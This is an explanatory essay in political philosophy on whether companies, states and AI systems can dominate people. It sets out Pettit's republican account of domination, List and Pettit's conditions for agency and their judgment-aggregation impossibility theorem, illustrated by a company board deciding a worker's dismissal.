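# Whether companies, states and AI systems are the kind of agent that can dominate people

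## What domination is and what a dominator must be like

In political philosophy, domination is the condition of being subject to another agent's uncontrolled power to interfere in one's choices, whether or not the agent ever uses that power. The word comes from the Latin *dominus*, or master. Roman writers contrasted the slave, who lived at a master's will, with the *liber*, or free person, who was subject to nobody's will. In the late twentieth century, the historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit revived this contrast, and their work gave rise to a school called neo-republicanism, which is unrelated to the American party. Neo-republicans, or republicans for short, hold that political freedom is the absence of domination.

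Most of them also hold that only an agent can dominate, which includes a person or an organised body such as a company or a government, but not a hurricane. Much of the power over people's lives now sits with corporations, markets, scoring algorithms, and AI systems that plan and act on their own, and whether these can dominate anyone is open to debate. That question is separate from whether their power does harm. A drought harms people without dominating them. A gentle master may do his slaves no further harm and still dominate them completely. To decide whether something can dominate, we need a definition of domination and an account of what a dominator must be like.

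### The kind master

The argument usually starts from a master who never interferes. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, describes a slave who does as he wants, but only because his benevolent master permits it. Suppose she never orders or punishes him in his whole life. On the view of liberty that Isaiah Berlin made famous, people are free so far as nobody interferes with them, so this slave is free. Republicans take this as a sign that the view is wrong. The master need not be kind. Blunt (2015), in *On the Source, Site, and Modes of Domination*, points out that a slothful owner would do as well. The slave would then have each of his options because his owner does not care to take it away, or has not yet done so.

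The same is true in less extreme cases. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, describes an employer with the power to fire an employee for speaking out for or against the government. At election time the employer lets the employee say anything, and the employee speaks without suffering for it. In Pettit's terms, the employee still has only latitude, not liberty, because the employer's will decides what happens.

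In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit defined domination in three parts. One agent dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices open to the other.

The word "capacity" means that power counts even when it is unused, as in the case of the kind master. In Pettit's current account, an agent interferes with a choice by removing an option, replacing it with a worse one (typically by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it through deceit or manipulation, or credibly threatening any of these. Because the definition refers to certain choices, domination can be partial. An employer might dominate someone's political speech but have no power over whom they marry. Pettit now gives most weight to the basic liberties, the choices that matter for flourishing in a given society. Even for these he does not require absolute protection, only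 enough that people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

The word "arbitrary" caused the most trouble, because many readers took it to mean unjust or unreasonable. On that reading, nobody could say who dominates whom without first settling what justice requires. Pettit uses the word more descriptively, to mean roughly "unchecked". He distinguishes an arbitrary power of interference, which nobody checks, from a power of arbitrary interference, which sounds like a power to do unreasonable things. According to Simpson, Pettit had replaced "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled" by 2012. I control a power of interference if its holder can use it only on terms that I impose.

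Simpson gives a good example of this. To cut down on drinking, I give you the key to my alcohol cabinet and make you promise to hand it back only at a day's notice. When I ask for the key and you make me wait, you restrict my choice, but you do it on my terms, so you interfere without dominating me. But if you impose the same delay because I annoy you, or because you have decided for yourself that it would be good for me, you dominate me.

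The second version matters because one of its two motives is good. For Pettit, freedom requires independence of other people's wills, "even the goodwill of others". Moral conviction is not enough either, since a master who believes that interfering would be wrong may still give in to malice or weakness of will. The check has to come from outside the master's own preferences. Frank Lovett, the other leading theorist of domination in this tradition, and the philosopher Christian List disagree with Pettit about which outside checks are enough. They require only that impartial rules constrain the power, whether or not the people under it control those rules. That dispute concerns the position of the weaker party and makes little difference to what the stronger party must be like.

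A dominator does not need legal standing either. Some theorists, including Henry Richardson and James Bohman, hold that a gunman who demands a wallet does not dominate his victim, because he can compel the victim but cannot put him under an obligation, as a slave-owner backed by law can. Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, also resists the usual republican view that a mugger dominates, but on structural grounds. Blunt has a strong reply to Richardson and Bohman. Traffickers today hold people in debt bondage that no legal institution recognises. If domination required official recognition, these people would not count as dominated, although their lives differ from legal slavery in little except legal status. Whether an entity can dominate people therefore depends on what it can do to them, and an entity that no statute mentions could in principle qualify.

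### Why a flood has no subjects

Disease and bad weather can ruin a life more thoroughly than most masters do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) gives the standard reason for saying that they dominate only metaphorically, which is that domination is a complaint against other people. Someone who loses a house to a flood may have a complaint against the officials who neglected the levees, but not against the rain.

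The contrast with nature shows that domination has a social source, but it leaves open whether a particular agent has to be doing the dominating, as the encyclopedia's entry acknowledges. People make laws, markets and customs and can change them, so a complaint about them is a social complaint, unlike a complaint about hail. Theorists who attribute domination to social structures themselves start from this open question.

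Pettit and Lovett conclude that a dominator must be an agent because a slave depends on someone's will. On page 52 of *Republicanism*, Pettit states that the dominating party is always a personal or collective agent, and that a system or network alone cannot dominate. Lovett says that to be dominated is to have a master, and that a master must have a general ability to act intentionally on beliefs and desires. The reasoning seems to be that a person can depend on permission only if there is someone who could give or withhold it. Pettit also treats the need to stay in favour with the powerful as a mark of unfreedom, and Simpson builds one of his arguments on this point. A slave has reason to flatter his master because the master's feelings about him affect what the master does. Villagers may bring offerings to a volcano, but the offerings don't affect whether it erupts.

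Niko Kolodny, whose 2023 book is the target of Pettit's 2026 paper, thinks the deeper evil is subordination, meaning inferior rank, and that only individual, natural persons can subordinate anyone. On his view, ranking a person below a collective body would be a kind of category mistake. If the complaint about domination were at bottom a complaint about rank, the test for a dominator would be much stricter, and companies and machines would fail it. Pettit ties domination to the power to interfere, so they could still qualify. Kolodny also grants that subjection to an alien power may be objectionable even where nobody ranks above anybody else.

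### What makes something an agent

Philosophers usually define agency as the capacity to act intentionally, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* also reports a case for extending the word to beings that cannot do that. Lovett's requirement is for the intentional sort. The most useful account of it for present purposes comes from List and Pettit's book *Group Agency* (2011), because they wrote it to cover things other than human beings. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, states the conditions exactly. An intentional agent is an entity, in some environment, that has at least:

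- representational states, which encode its beliefs about how things are;
- motivational states, which encode its desires or goals about how things are to be;
- a capacity to act in its environment on the basis of both, in pursuit of the goals and in line with the beliefs.

Somebody believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea, and goes to the kitchen. The belief and the desire together explain the walk and make sense of it. Under the definition, an internal state is a belief because of the part it plays in steering the system. The definition does not mention a brain, feelings or consciousness, so List can apply it to animals, robots and firms, whose decision procedures can give them attitudes of their own.

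A system also has to do all this tolerably well. If its representations bore no relation to its surroundings, and its movements bore none to its goals, there would be no point in saying it had representations or goals. *Group Agency* divides the standards of rationality into three kinds. Attitudes should fit the facts, so that representations change when the evidence does. They should fit one another, which rules out believing a thing and its opposite, or intending an end while rejecting every means to it. And they should fit action, so an agent that wants something and believes a certain step will bring it about should tend to take that step. List and Pettit ask that a system meet these standards reasonably well under favourable conditions, not perfectly, which would exclude every human being.

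Their opening example of an agent is deliberately simple. A small robot on wheels moves about a table top that has cylinders on it. The robot has arms, and eyes that scan the table. When a cylinder is lying on its side, the robot goes to it and stands it up. When all the cylinders are upright, it leaves them as they are.

The robot meets all three conditions. One of its internal states varies with where the cylinders are and whether they have fallen, and so represents them. Another sets its goal, a table with every cylinder upright. The robot moves as the two states together would lead us to expect, and continues to do so when somebody knocks over a different cylinder in a different place. Standards of rationality also apply to it. If it kept rolling to an empty corner to lift a cylinder that was no longer there, its representations would not fit the facts. If it registered one cylinder as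 both upright and fallen, its attitudes would conflict. If it registered the fall, kept its goal, and rolled the other way, its action would not fit its attitudes.

The robot also passes Daniel Dennett's test for agency, which List quotes. Under this test, anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" is an intentional system. Taking the intentional stance means treating a thing as if it had beliefs and desires and predicting its behaviour from them. Someone who knows the robot's goal can predict how it will respond to any arrangement of cylinders without opening its casing.

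Imagine that a child at the table wants one of the cylinders on its side, as a tunnel for a toy train. Each time she lays it down, the robot stands it up again. The robot is an agent, and it does not frustrate her choice by accident, since it works to keep the cylinder upright. Even so, it would be odd to call the robot her master. It represents cylinders and their positions, but not her or the fact that she has chosen to have a cylinder on its side. When she does get her tunnel for a minute, it is not because the robot permits it, since the robot has no way of deciding to let her keep it. She also could not flatter it or bargain with it. In these respects she is closer to the villagers under the volcano than to the slave.

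### What a dominator needs besides agency

The first thing the robot lacks is knowledge. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit requires a dominator to have "the cognitive resources required for interference". *Up Close and Personal*, a conference paper on who dominates whom at work, takes these to include some knowledge of how one's actions affect their victims and some ability to target them. A slave-owner is a clear case, knowing exactly whom a command will reach and which behaviour it will stop. But the paper admits that the requirement is otherwise hard to specify, because Pettit also wants to count the distant owners of a large corporation, who may know the workers only as numbers on a page. Such owners can know at most the type of person they affect and the type of effect they have, so if they count as dominators, a dominator need not know its victims individually. The robot lacks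 even what seems to be the minimum, an understanding that there are people who have certain options and that a given act would take an option away, make it worse or disguise it.

For Pettit, a dominator must also know that it has the power, though the people it dominates need not. He allows that they may learn only afterwards that they were at another's mercy for some years. Suppose a man has a key in a drawer that happens to open his neighbour's front door, but he doesn't know that it does. Pettit would say that he has the material means of interfering with her but not the power to interfere, because he could not set out to use the key for that purpose. He would acquire the power just by learning what the key opens.

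Pettit names Philippe Van Parijs as someone who rejects the condition that interference must be knowing. Without that condition, an entity could interfere with people while having no conception of them. But the table-top robot would then count as interfering with the child, and so would a fallen tree across a road, which would make domination harder to distinguish from misfortune. That is a good reason for a theory of domination to keep the condition, whatever one decides about freedom in general.

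A dominator must also be able to choose whether to interfere, which the robot could not do. *Up Close and Personal* isolates this condition with a human case, in which a kidnapper forces someone at gunpoint to act as jailer to another victim. The jailer is a full agent who knows whom he is locking up and does it intentionally. But he does not dominate the prisoner, because her confinement reflects her subjection to the kidnapper's will, which also governs the jailer.

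The jailer can choose in one sense, since he could refuse and be shot, but he has no alternative that anyone could expect him to accept. *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* applies this standard to states, arguing that a state has no acceptable alternative to remaining in existence, so it does not remain voluntarily and does not dominate its members merely by continuing to exist. Pettit has extended the idea to a bank that refuses a loan because the standards of its trade require it to. He says the bank then operates like a force of nature. That seems too generous as a general rule, because banks interpret their lending standards, make exceptions to them and sometimes help to write them, and can easily claim to have no choice. Whether an entity has discretion depends on whether it had an acceptable alternative, and its own account is weak evidence of that.

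When an apparent dominator turns out to have no discretion, someone else may have it, as the kidnapper does in the jailer's case. The law may have removed it, or the people who would otherwise suffer the interference may have it themselves, in which case they are to that extent free. There may also be cases in which nobody has it.

An agent restrained only by goodwill or moral principle still has discretion to interfere, which is why a kind master is still a master. But Simpson notes a passage in which Pettit accepts that an internal restraint can be enough to remove that discretion if it disables the agent, as a phobia does. Someone with a paralysing terror of dogs, for example, cannot set them on a trespasser even if he wants to. The distinction is therefore between being unwilling to interfere and being unable to, and it is usually clear which applies to a human being. Pettit's examples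 give less guidance about an agent that has no such fear or incapacity but whose settled character makes interference unthinkable to it.

### Thermostats

An account of agency that counts a robot concerned only with cylinders as an agent is open to the objection that it is too broad. A thermostat has one state that varies with the room's temperature and another that sets the target temperature, and it switches the boiler on and off accordingly. If a thermostat is an agent, the word seems too broad to be useful. Andric (2014), in *Can groups be autonomous rational agents?*, raises the related objection that List and Pettit's conditions would make a car together with its driver an agent in its own right.

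Dennett's adverb "voluminously" partly answers the question. A thermostat registers only one thing and can do only one thing about it, so describing its beliefs yields no predictions that a wiring diagram would not give just as easily. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, begins his own account with a similar requirement, that an agent pursue its goals flexibly across varied scenarios. The robot meets this requirement to a modest degree, because it copes with cylinders anywhere on the table and plots a different course to each. This makes agency a matter of degree with no sharp lower limit, as one should probably expect.

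The better answer, though, is that it matters little to the theory of domination whether the thermostat is an agent. Even if it is, it has no representation of people or their options, and it cannot choose to leave the heating on. A shivering tenant is therefore not under the thermostat's power, though she may well be under the power of the landlord who put a locked box over it. On this view, the basic conditions of agency exclude few things, since a great many meet or nearly meet them. The requirements of intentional interference and discretion exclude most of the things that cannot dominate.

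### Whether a dominator must be able to answer for itself

Other critics think List and Pettit's account is too thin in a different way. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) grants that the account describes the mechanics of agency but objects that it leaves out deliberation. On this view, besides processing beliefs and desires, an agent considers whether it has reason to act on a desire and assesses its own ends. List and Pettit do add a capacity for practical reasoning and critical reflection later in their book. But making that capacity part of the definition of agency would exclude dogs and toddlers, so it seems better to treat it as a further property that some agents have.

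Pettit has a name for the agents that have it. He distinguishes personal from non-personal agency. A personal agent can take part in the practice of making commitments and being answerable for them: it can speak for itself, give its word, understand a claim that someone makes on it, and accept blame when it defaults. What counts is the ability to play this part, and the material the agent consists of is beside the point, so in *Group Agency* a company can be a person in this sense. The table-top robot is an agent and not a person, and so is a dog. (Moral agency, the capacity to act on judgments of right and wrong, is closely related and asks for more than intentional agency.)

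One argument that a dominator must be a personal agent starts from the idea that domination is something people complain of. People resent those who dominate them, and resentment seems misplaced towards something that could never understand it. Steven Lukes, a theorist of power, takes a similar view of power in general. In *Nobody to shoot* (Lukes and Hayward 2012), he holds that the powerful are the individual or collective actors whom one can reasonably hold responsible for limits on other people's freedom. His co-author, Clarissa Hayward, rejects this restriction because it would exclude from the study of power those social constraints that are unequal and remediable but for which no such actor is responsible.

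On the other side, Pettit's definition does not include answerability, and a complaint about someone need not be addressed to them. A slave can take his grievance to a court, to the neighbours or to posterity. If his owner has so little conscience that no appeal moves him, the slave is no freer for that, and if anything his position is worse. This is a fair point, but it does not settle the question, because such an owner understands the appeal and does not care. A decisive case would need a master who could interfere knowingly and at will in people's choices but could not understand what they were complaining about.

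Anyone who understands other people well enough to manipulate or threaten them can generally also follow their complaints, and an organisation has members who can do so on its behalf. That may be why republicans have never had to decide whether a dominator must be answerable. A machine, however, could have the first ability without the second, and whether it counted as a dominator would then depend on the answer. Until someone gives a better argument either way, answerability should be listed as a disputed condition.

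### The six conditions

All of this concerns what an entity must be like to be capable of dominating. Whether it actually dominates anyone depends also on its having the power to interfere with them, and on their lacking control over that power. A well-checked government may satisfy every condition and dominate nobody. One can hold a company, a state, a market or an AI system up against the same six:

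1. Representation: it has states that depict how things are, as beliefs do.
2. Motivation: it has states that set how things are to be, as desires and goals do.
3. Rationality: its representations respond to evidence, its attitudes mostly fit together, and its actions follow from them.
4. Intentional interference: it can interfere in people's choices on purpose, knowing enough about them, and about its own power, to do so.
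5. Discretion: whether it interferes depends on its own will, so that it could do so or refrain.
6. Answerability (disputed): it can grasp reasons and complaints that people address to it.

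## A company and its workers

Most workers, if asked who has power over them at work, would name the boss. *Up Close and Personal* treats this as the usual republican answer too. An employer can change a worker's hours, set the pace of her work and dismiss her, and employment contracts almost always leave managers wide room to decide such things as they go along. She would lose a lot by leaving. At worst she would face poverty, and even at best she would give up the standing and contacts she has built up and end up with a similar boss. The employer usually loses little by replacing her. A legal right to contest unfair dismissal before an impartial body reduces the employer's power over her, but she has hardly any control over the power that remains.

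"The boss" is ambiguous, though. A worker's contract is often with a company, which is neither her line manager nor its shareholders. If "the company" is just a name for some of these people, they are her only masters. If it has a will of its own, she may be subject to that as well. So we need to know whether a company can hold a judgment that is more than a restatement of its directors' views.

### Three directors and a dismissal

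Suppose a board of three directors, A, B and C, has to decide whether to dismiss a warehouse worker whose supervisor says she broke a safety rule. Company policy requires dismissal if she broke the rule and dismissal is a proportionate penalty, and forbids it otherwise. A thinks both conditions are met. B thinks she broke the rule but that dismissal is too harsh. C thinks dismissal is a proportionate penalty but that she didn't break the rule.

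| | She broke the rule | Dismissal is proportionate | Dismiss her |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each director's opinions are consistent, the board's are inconsistent if it decides each question by majority vote. It then holds that the employee broke the rule, that dismissal is proportionate, that policy requires dismissal in exactly such a case, and that she should stay. No director holds all four of these views. A company that formed its opinions this way would fail the rationality condition whenever its directors split like A, B and C.

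The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described the pattern in 1986 for courts with several judges, where one majority may find that there was a contract, another that the defendant broke it, and a third that he is not liable. The general problem, which Pettit calls the discursive dilemma, does not depend on legal doctrine or company policy. List (2009) explains in *The theory of judgment aggregation* that majority judgments can contradict one another exactly when the agenda includes three or more propositions that cannot all be true together, although any smaller selection of them can be. Given the policy, "She broke the rule", "dismissal is proportionate" and "she should stay" are three such propositions.

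A company also doesn't avoid the problem by voting on one thing at a time, because its earlier decisions stay on the record. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, imagine a political party that resolves in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to vote on cutting other spending, and the two earlier votes bear on that decision whether or not the members remember them.

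### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved that a large family of rules has the same defect as majority voting.

Their theorem concerns a group of two or more people and a list of propositions that includes at least P, Q, the conjunction "P and Q", and the negation of that conjunction. For the board, P is that she broke the rule and Q is that dismissal is proportionate. Given the policy, accepting "P and Q" amounts to deciding to dismiss her. A person's judgments are the propositions on the list that the person accepts, and the theorem assumes that everyone's judgments are:

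- complete, so that for each proposition on the list the person accepts either it or its negation;
- consistent, so that the person never accepts both;
- deductively closed, so that the person accepts everything on the list that follows from the judgments they already hold.

An aggregation function is a rule that turns everybody's judgments into a set of judgments for the group. List and Pettit place three conditions on it.

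- *Universal domain*: the rule works for every possible combination of individual judgments, provided each person's are complete, consistent and closed. The board may not rely on its directors happening to agree.
- *Anonymity*: if people swap judgments with one another, the group's judgments stay the same. How many directors hold an opinion can matter, but not which ones.
- *Systematicity*: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on what individuals think about that proposition, and depends on it in the same way for every proposition. If the same directors support two propositions, the board accepts both or neither.

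The theorem is that no aggregation function satisfies all three conditions and always gives the group complete, consistent and deductively closed judgments.

The proof is short for a board of three. Anonymity and systematicity together require the board to treat any two propositions with the same number of supporters alike. P has two supporters (A and B), Q has two (A and C), and the negation of "P and Q" has two (B and C), so the board must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, closure commits it to "P and Q", which contradicts the third. If it rejects them, completeness forces it to accept not-P, not-Q, and "P and Q". But "P and Q" entails P, which contradicts not-P. The board cannot avoid the contradiction by refusing to consider this combination of opinions, because universal domain rules that out. List and Pettit prove the result for groups of every size.

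Majority voting, a two-thirds rule and a unanimity rule all meet the three conditions, so each must sometimes leave the group with gaps or contradictions. List reports a later theorem by Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees, which shows that if a group drops anonymity but keeps the other requirements, the only rules left make one member a dictator.

### What a board can do about it

A company that has to reach decisions must therefore give up something. One option is to rely on its directors' opinions not being too scattered. Majority voting gives consistent results for an odd number of people if they can be lined up so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. The majority then always agrees with the person in the middle. A, B and C cannot form such a line, because each of them is alone on one of the three questions and would have to stand at an end,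 and a line has only two ends.

The board could instead require a larger majority. With three connected questions, guaranteeing consistency takes a majority of more than two-thirds, which for three directors means all of them. These three don't all agree on any of the questions, so the board would reach no judgments and the worker would keep her job by default. List and Pettit remark that in most situations a group run like this could not get anything done. Alternatively, the company could give somebody authority to settle conflicts. List and Pettit think many corporations implicitly give their directors this authority, though shareholders could still revolt.

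The premise-based procedure, the method that has mattered most for the theory, gives up systematicity. The board votes only on the premises and accepts whatever follows from them. A majority thinks the worker broke the rule, and a majority thinks dismissal is proportionate, so the company dismisses her, even though two of the three directors would have kept her. The company's judgments are now consistent, and it can give her a reason for each of them.

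A group can even commit itself to something that all its members oppose. List and Pettit describe an employee-owned firm in which three workers decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do so if the danger is serious, the device effective and the loss of pay bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these premises and accepts the other two, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each premise has majority support, so a premise-based procedure, in which the workers vote on each premise separately, commits the firm to the sacrifice.

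The procedure also affects what the warehouse worker would have to argue. B and C already agree that she should stay, so arguing for that conclusion would not help her. She could save her job by convincing B that she never broke the rule, or by convincing C, who already believes she is innocent, that dismissal would be too harsh even for someone who had broken it. Arguing to B that dismissal is too harsh would change nothing, because B has already voted against it on that ground.

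If the board voted on the conclusion alone, it would keep her, so the same opinions can lead to opposite decisions depending on the procedure. Pettit also describes a less mechanical procedure, in which the members vote on each question as it comes up, check the result against their earlier votes, and discuss which vote to give up if there is a conflict. This board could reach a consistent position by giving up any one of the three majority votes, and the directors' opinions don't determine which one. Pettit therefore says that a group agent has to make up its mind as it goes along, and that whatever mind it forms will be its own.

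### How a company learns and acts

To be an agent, a company needs judgments that are consistent, guide what it does and change when the evidence does. Consistency alone is not enough, since a spreadsheet could apply the premise-based rule. Pettit contrasts a company with strangers on a beach who form a human chain to rescue a drowning child. They act together well, but there may be no answer to what the group would have done had there been a life raft, or had the child been on a crumbling cliff, beyond what those individuals would probably have thought of. The rescuers have a plan for this rescue, but they lack a company's procedures for making plans in new situations.

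Suppose a camera recording turns up a week after the dismissal and shows that someone else broke the rule. The worker appeals, a panel watches the recording, the personnel office corrects her file, and payroll starts paying her again. The company has changed its representation of what happened and acted accordingly. Pettit requires this capacity to survive changes of staff, so the company should be able to do the same even if the people on the panel joined yesterday.

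A person carries out every one of those steps. Bees serve the hive more or less automatically, and Pettit doubts that human beings could ever form a group agent in that way. The members of a company have to go along with it intentionally, at least in the sense that they know their work contributes to what it does, but they need not do so voluntarily. Pettit gives the example of workers who sign up because the alternative is starvation. He counts workers among a company's members, so the woman in the warehouse helped to make up the agent that dismissed her. A conscript is likewise part of the army that holds him, and neither case is contradictory, because being a member of a body does not by itself give anyone control over it.

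### The company against the six conditions

An organised company can meet the first three conditions without much difficulty. Its accounts, personnel files and forecasts represent how things are, and its budgets and targets set its goals. Its procedures connect the two well enough, even if staff in one department sometimes believe something that staff in another have disproved.

A company also has discretion in the ordinary sense. The board in the example could have kept the worker, and it could change the dismissal policy next month. Competition may limit a company's options, but it rarely leaves only one.

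Intentional interference is the interesting condition for a large company, because its knowledge of people is spread over many offices. Suppose one of Pettit's distant owners, who knows her workers only as numbers, approves a plan to cut 300 of a factory's 2,000 jobs. She could not name any of the workers, but she knows that 300 people will lose the option of staying. If knowing the type of person and the type of effect is enough, she interferes knowingly. Another owner might only demand a higher return and never ask how the company will get it. She may cause the same 300 dismissals without having any particular option in mind, and it is much less clear that she interferes intentionally.

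The company cannot claim ignorance as its owners can. It cannot cut jobs until someone turns the number of cuts into a list of names. Head office knows how many jobs will go and why, local managers know whose, and the company has both pieces of knowledge in a form it can use. It therefore meets the condition better than its owners do, which is a reason to consider the company as well as the people at the top of it.

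The remaining condition, answerability, is disputed. A company can hear a grievance and reply to it, and Pettit argues that it can also commit itself. A person who announces an intention and does not act on it can say that he was mistaken about his own mind or that he changed it. A company cannot use the first excuse. When its board declares that it intends to make no compulsory redundancies before next year, the declaration creates the intention, so the board cannot have been mistaken about it. A company can also give up the second excuse if it has enough to gain from being trusted, for instance when it pledges to keep a plant open in return for a pay freeze. The workers can then hold it to its word. Members listen and understand on the company's behalf, but in roles that oblige it to respond. On similar grounds, Pettit and List hold that a company can be responsible for what it does.

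### A town that one company could ruin

A company can have this kind of power over people it does not employ. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025) mention the meat-processing company Hormel as a mainstay of Austin, Minnesota, where it offered well-paid jobs and its owners and managers were fully involved in civic life. If a company like that can leave, and the town could not survive without it, its position resembles the kind master's. The townspeople may do well for decades, but only as long as the people who control the company want to stay.

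Pettit counts it as domination when a large corporation can treat the local population or environment as it likes because its departure would put the community in serious economic danger. *Up Close and Personal* raises the difficulty that a board that moves a factory surely has no intentions about which restaurants will close or which schools will lose their teachers. The board could probably foresee such effects, but it may never have tried.

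Leaving a town is different from threatening to leave it. If the company goes, and a restaurant fails because the factory's workers no longer eat there, the owner has suffered a grave harm. But the company did not aim at any choice of his, and it is not obvious that he was under its power in the relevant sense. Suppose instead that the council is considering a tax or a limit on what the factory may discharge into the river, and the company lets it be known that it would move if the measure passed. It has then attached a penalty to one of the council's options, which is interference on Pettit's definition, and it knows whose choice it wants to affect. Even if the company says nothing, a council that has worked out what it could do will hesitate to propose the tax.

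Some companies have tried to govern territory themselves rather than just influence local government. Highsmith (2026), in *The New Corporate Enclaves*, compares SpaceX's recent efforts to escape democratic accountability with those of George Pullman and Walt Disney, who each sought governing independence through a version of the company town. Cities such as Chicago could once respond by annexing the territory, but Highsmith argues that local government law now prevents this and has made the new enclaves easier to create. A company that succeeds no longer needs to threaten to leave, because it helps make the rules that were supposed to restrain it.

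### Whether companies are fictions

All this assumes that a company's attitudes are more than a manner of speaking. The philosopher Anthony Quinton thought that saying a group believes something is always an indirect way of saying that its members do. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, quotes his example that the industrial working class is determined to resist laws against trade unions, which Quinton took to mean only that all or most industrial workers are. List allows that Quinton may be right about the working class, which is too amorphous to be an agent, but not about firms. In the dismissal case, "the company judged that she should go" cannot be shorthand for what most of its directors judged, because most of them judged the opposite.

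Pettit accepts something like the shorthand view in one kind of case. Thomas Hobbes thought that people could act as one body by letting a single spokesman settle its aims and beliefs. Pettit grants that such a group could be described as an individual with many helpers. Townsend (2013) reports in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* that Pettit calls Hobbes's position "redundant realism", because everything it says about the group could be restated in terms of individuals. So if a founder personally decides everything a firm thinks and does, the founder is the workers' master, and we should not count the firm as a second.

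Moen (2023) makes a more searching criticism in *Groups as fictional agents*. He accepts the impossibility theorem but denies that it shows the group has a mind. He holds that we should not credit a system with more mentality than we need to explain its behaviour, and he thinks the directors' own beliefs and preferences explain everything the board does. The directors can shape the result in two ways. Whoever sets the agenda can put only the conclusion to a vote, in which case the worker stays, or only the premises, in which case she is dismissed. Voters can also misreport their opinions. If B wants the worker to keep her job and knows how the others will vote, B can vote that she did not break the rule. The first premise then fails, and she is not dismissed. So if B and C vote sincerely and the company dismisses her, Moen would infer that they cared more about getting a premise right than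 about whether she stayed. Results in social choice theory show that voters can manipulate nearly every procedure short of dictatorship in this way.

List and Pettit often say that we cannot understand a company by looking only at its members, just as we cannot understand a person by looking only at neurons. Moen answers that directors, unlike neurons, have strategies. He adds that strategy can leave a group with beliefs that outsiders cannot make sense of. Suppose all three directors believe that the worker broke the rule, but B and C want her to stay and neither is sure of the other's vote. To be safe, both vote that she did not break it. The company's record now contains a finding that every director believes is false, and only the directors' motives can explain why.

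Moen is right that directors often have more control than the voting tables suggest, and Pettit does not really dispute this. In a footnote that refers to Moen's work, Pettit says that a group's members remain ultimately in charge and that group agency does not take away their power. They disagree about whether the idea of the company as an agent is still needed if its members control it. The idea seems to matter most in old and large organisations. Suppose that ten years on the board has three new directors, who have never discussed the dismissal policy, and a manager applies it to another worker. Moen could say that the new directors have chosen not to repeal it, and in a thin sense they have. But someone who wants to know what will happen to the next worker who breaks the rule will learn more from the policy, the records and the appeals procedure than from the directors' preferences. Moen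 himself allows that it can be useful to predict a group by treating it as an agent. A group that we can reliably predict in that way passes Dennett's test for agency, so there is little difference between a group that is usefully treated as an agent and one that really is an agent.

Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, argues that there are no group agents, only individuals who synchronise their intentions after agreeing, at least tacitly, to belong to a group. Spiegel draws on the anthropologist Michael Tomasello's account of how human cooperation evolved, and answers List and Pettit's three main arguments. The first argument is that treating groups as agents gives simpler explanations. Spiegel replies that a convenient description proves nothing about what exists. The laws of thermodynamics, for example, are simpler than a description of every particle but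 reduce to one. The second argument is that a group's attitudes depend on its members' attitudes without matching them issue by issue. Spiegel replies that the impossibility results show only that the attempt to combine the members' opinions failed, and that it is more sensible to relax the conditions than to conclude that the group has a mind of its own. The third argument is that we need group agents in order to hold anyone responsible for certain wrongs. Spiegel gives the example of Facebook, which an American regulator fined about five billion dollars after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, and points out that the cost may fall on employees and investors who knew nothing about the matter.

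The last point matters for punishment, but it tells us little about who has power over whom. The thermodynamic comparison helps Spiegel less than it seems to. Physicists can explain temperature by the motion of particles, and nobody concludes that temperature is a fiction or that a hot stove cannot burn. Pettit can likewise agree that a company consists only of people and their arrangements, since he claims that people arranged in this way meet the requirements for agency. Spiegel and Pettit are closest on the second argument, where both think that a group must relax the conditions to reach a usable result. Pettit adds that once the group has a standing way of doing so and acts on the results, it has done what an agent needs to do. If agency depends on how a system works, as the opening section defines it, Pettit has the stronger argument. Someone who thinks agency requires a single conscious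 subject will side with Spiegel, but will need a different definition.

A worker is subject to uncontrolled power whether or not the company is itself an agent. If the sceptics are right that it isn't, the power belongs to people acting together, and a republican can object to it just the same.

### The company, its managers, or both

*Up Close and Personal* argues that managers always have some discretion, so a firm in which they only enforce the owners' decisions is unrealistic. Owners decide what the firm makes, how much of it and where. Managers may be free to decide how fast a person works from minute to minute, what she wears and what counts as a bad attitude. The paper concludes that many workers have two dominators, the owners and the managers.

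If a manager only passes on the company's decisions, counting both as dominators counts one power twice. Suppose policy obliges a manager to dismiss anyone who is late three times, and he would lose his own job if he ignored it. He is then in much the same position as the jailer whom a kidnapper forces to stand guard, and the worker is subject to the company's power alone. But suppose the policy lets managers dismiss people for poor attitude, and head office never asks questions. The manager can then keep or dismiss the worker as he likes, so she has to keep him happy. The company also has power over her, since it could overrule the manager, take away his authority or close the warehouse. She has only one job to lose, so her stakes are not doubled, but she does have two wills to worry about, and the favour of one does not protect her against the other.

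In practice, a supervisor's power is separate from the company's if a check on one would leave the other in place. An appeals panel inside the company may stop a supervisor from dismissing people he dislikes, but it would not prevent the company from moving the warehouse to another country. A union veto over the move would still leave the supervisor free to dismiss them. These are separate powers because each needs its own remedy. If the supervisor had only been carrying out company policy, control over that policy would have dealt with both.

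By the same test, A, B and C are not three further masters. Given how the others voted, any one of them could have prevented the worker's dismissal by changing one vote, but none could have dismissed her alone. Only the board could do that, acting for the company. But a director who regularly decided which questions the others voted on, and could thereby get most dismissals through or stop them, would have a power of his own, and the workers would have reason to want a check on him in particular.

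## A state and the people who could overthrow it

The warehouse worker's main protection against her employer is the law, which can forbid unfair dismissal and give her a tribunal to complain to. But the state that enforces this law can also tax her, imprison her and take her house to build a road. Republicans use *dominium* for domination by private parties, such as employers, husbands and criminals, and *imperium* for domination by the state. The state reduces dominium by punishing people who interfere with others, but this power also exposes everyone to imperium.

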